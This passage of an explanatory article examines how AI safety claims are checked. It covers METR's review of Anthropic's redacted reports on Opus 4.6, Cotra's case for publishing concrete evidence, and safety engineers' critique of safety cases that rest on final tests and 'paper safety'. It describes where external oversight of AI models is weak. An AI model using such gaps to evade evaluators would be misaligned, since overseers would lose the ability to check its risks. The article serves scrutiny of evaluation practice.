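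Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, Brinsa reports. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to progress faster. This is a better reason for secrecy than a drug company has for hiding a failed trial, because if rapid progress is part of the danger, publishing ways to speed it up could make the danger worse.

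Readers who cannot see the evidence must also allow for the chance that METR misjudged it. Suppose METR is 95% confident in a conclusion, and a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that METR misjudged the hidden evidence. In the worst case, where the conclusion is false whenever METR misjudged the evidence, the reader's doubt is 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%. Further statements by METR about the same evidence would do little to reduce that doubt.

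Bot Mutiny lists two concerns about incentives. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Readers who can't see the evidence have to consider these incentives, though neither shows that the conclusions were wrong.

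Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued in September that verifying companies' safety claims was the wrong first step, because most of the claims were too vague to verify. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, wanted companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible. She gave three benefits:

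- Companies could copy each other's safety methods. They seldom share details privately, for legal and social reasons, so public documents are the main way they learn about each other's work.
- Scientists outside the industry could help to set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they gain much less than company employees do from moving fast.
- Outsiders could judge the evaluators, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones.

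She accepted that some redaction was unavoidable and that readers would have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she did not want readers to have to trust evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. The November assessment fell well short of that standard. METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when independent readers would be most useful.

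### What safety engineers object to

Researchers who work on safety cases in older industries object instead to how much AI safety cases depend on final tests. Feakins and colleagues compare an AI model with an aircraft engine. Engineers test engines by simulating collisions with birds, but airlines trust an engine because of a long series of design decisions made to reduce the chance of harm, and the test is only one part of that series.

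Feakins and colleagues also found faults in how some of the arguments fit together. In one published framework, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results are enough, so a narrow finding can pass for a broad verdict. They also warn against writing separate safety cases for individual stages of development, such as initial training, because decisions at one stage can create hazards at another.

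Their larger fear is "paper safety", the rubber-stamping that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod case. Some AI researchers have proposed a remedy like his, in which a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous accompanies the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the people who invented them meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That is a fair point about history, but the ministry's decision doesn't show that arguing for danger fails to uncover errors.

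The critique applies only partly to Anthropic's reports. The first claim about Opus 4.6 concerns how Anthropic trains its models, and the August report makes a similar claim, so neither report relies on final tests alone. But METR judged that the argument about training had significant issues, and the reassurance about Opus 4.6 still depended heavily on not having found anything bad.

Cotra would spend the next year's effort on investigations that look more like ordinary science and less like checking a structured argument, while the safety engineers want developers to build that argument from the beginning and keep it up to date. The staff survey suggests that developers need both. A carefully structured argument would have exposed the jump from "less than 50%" to "very low" before publication, but someone would still have had to find better evidence.
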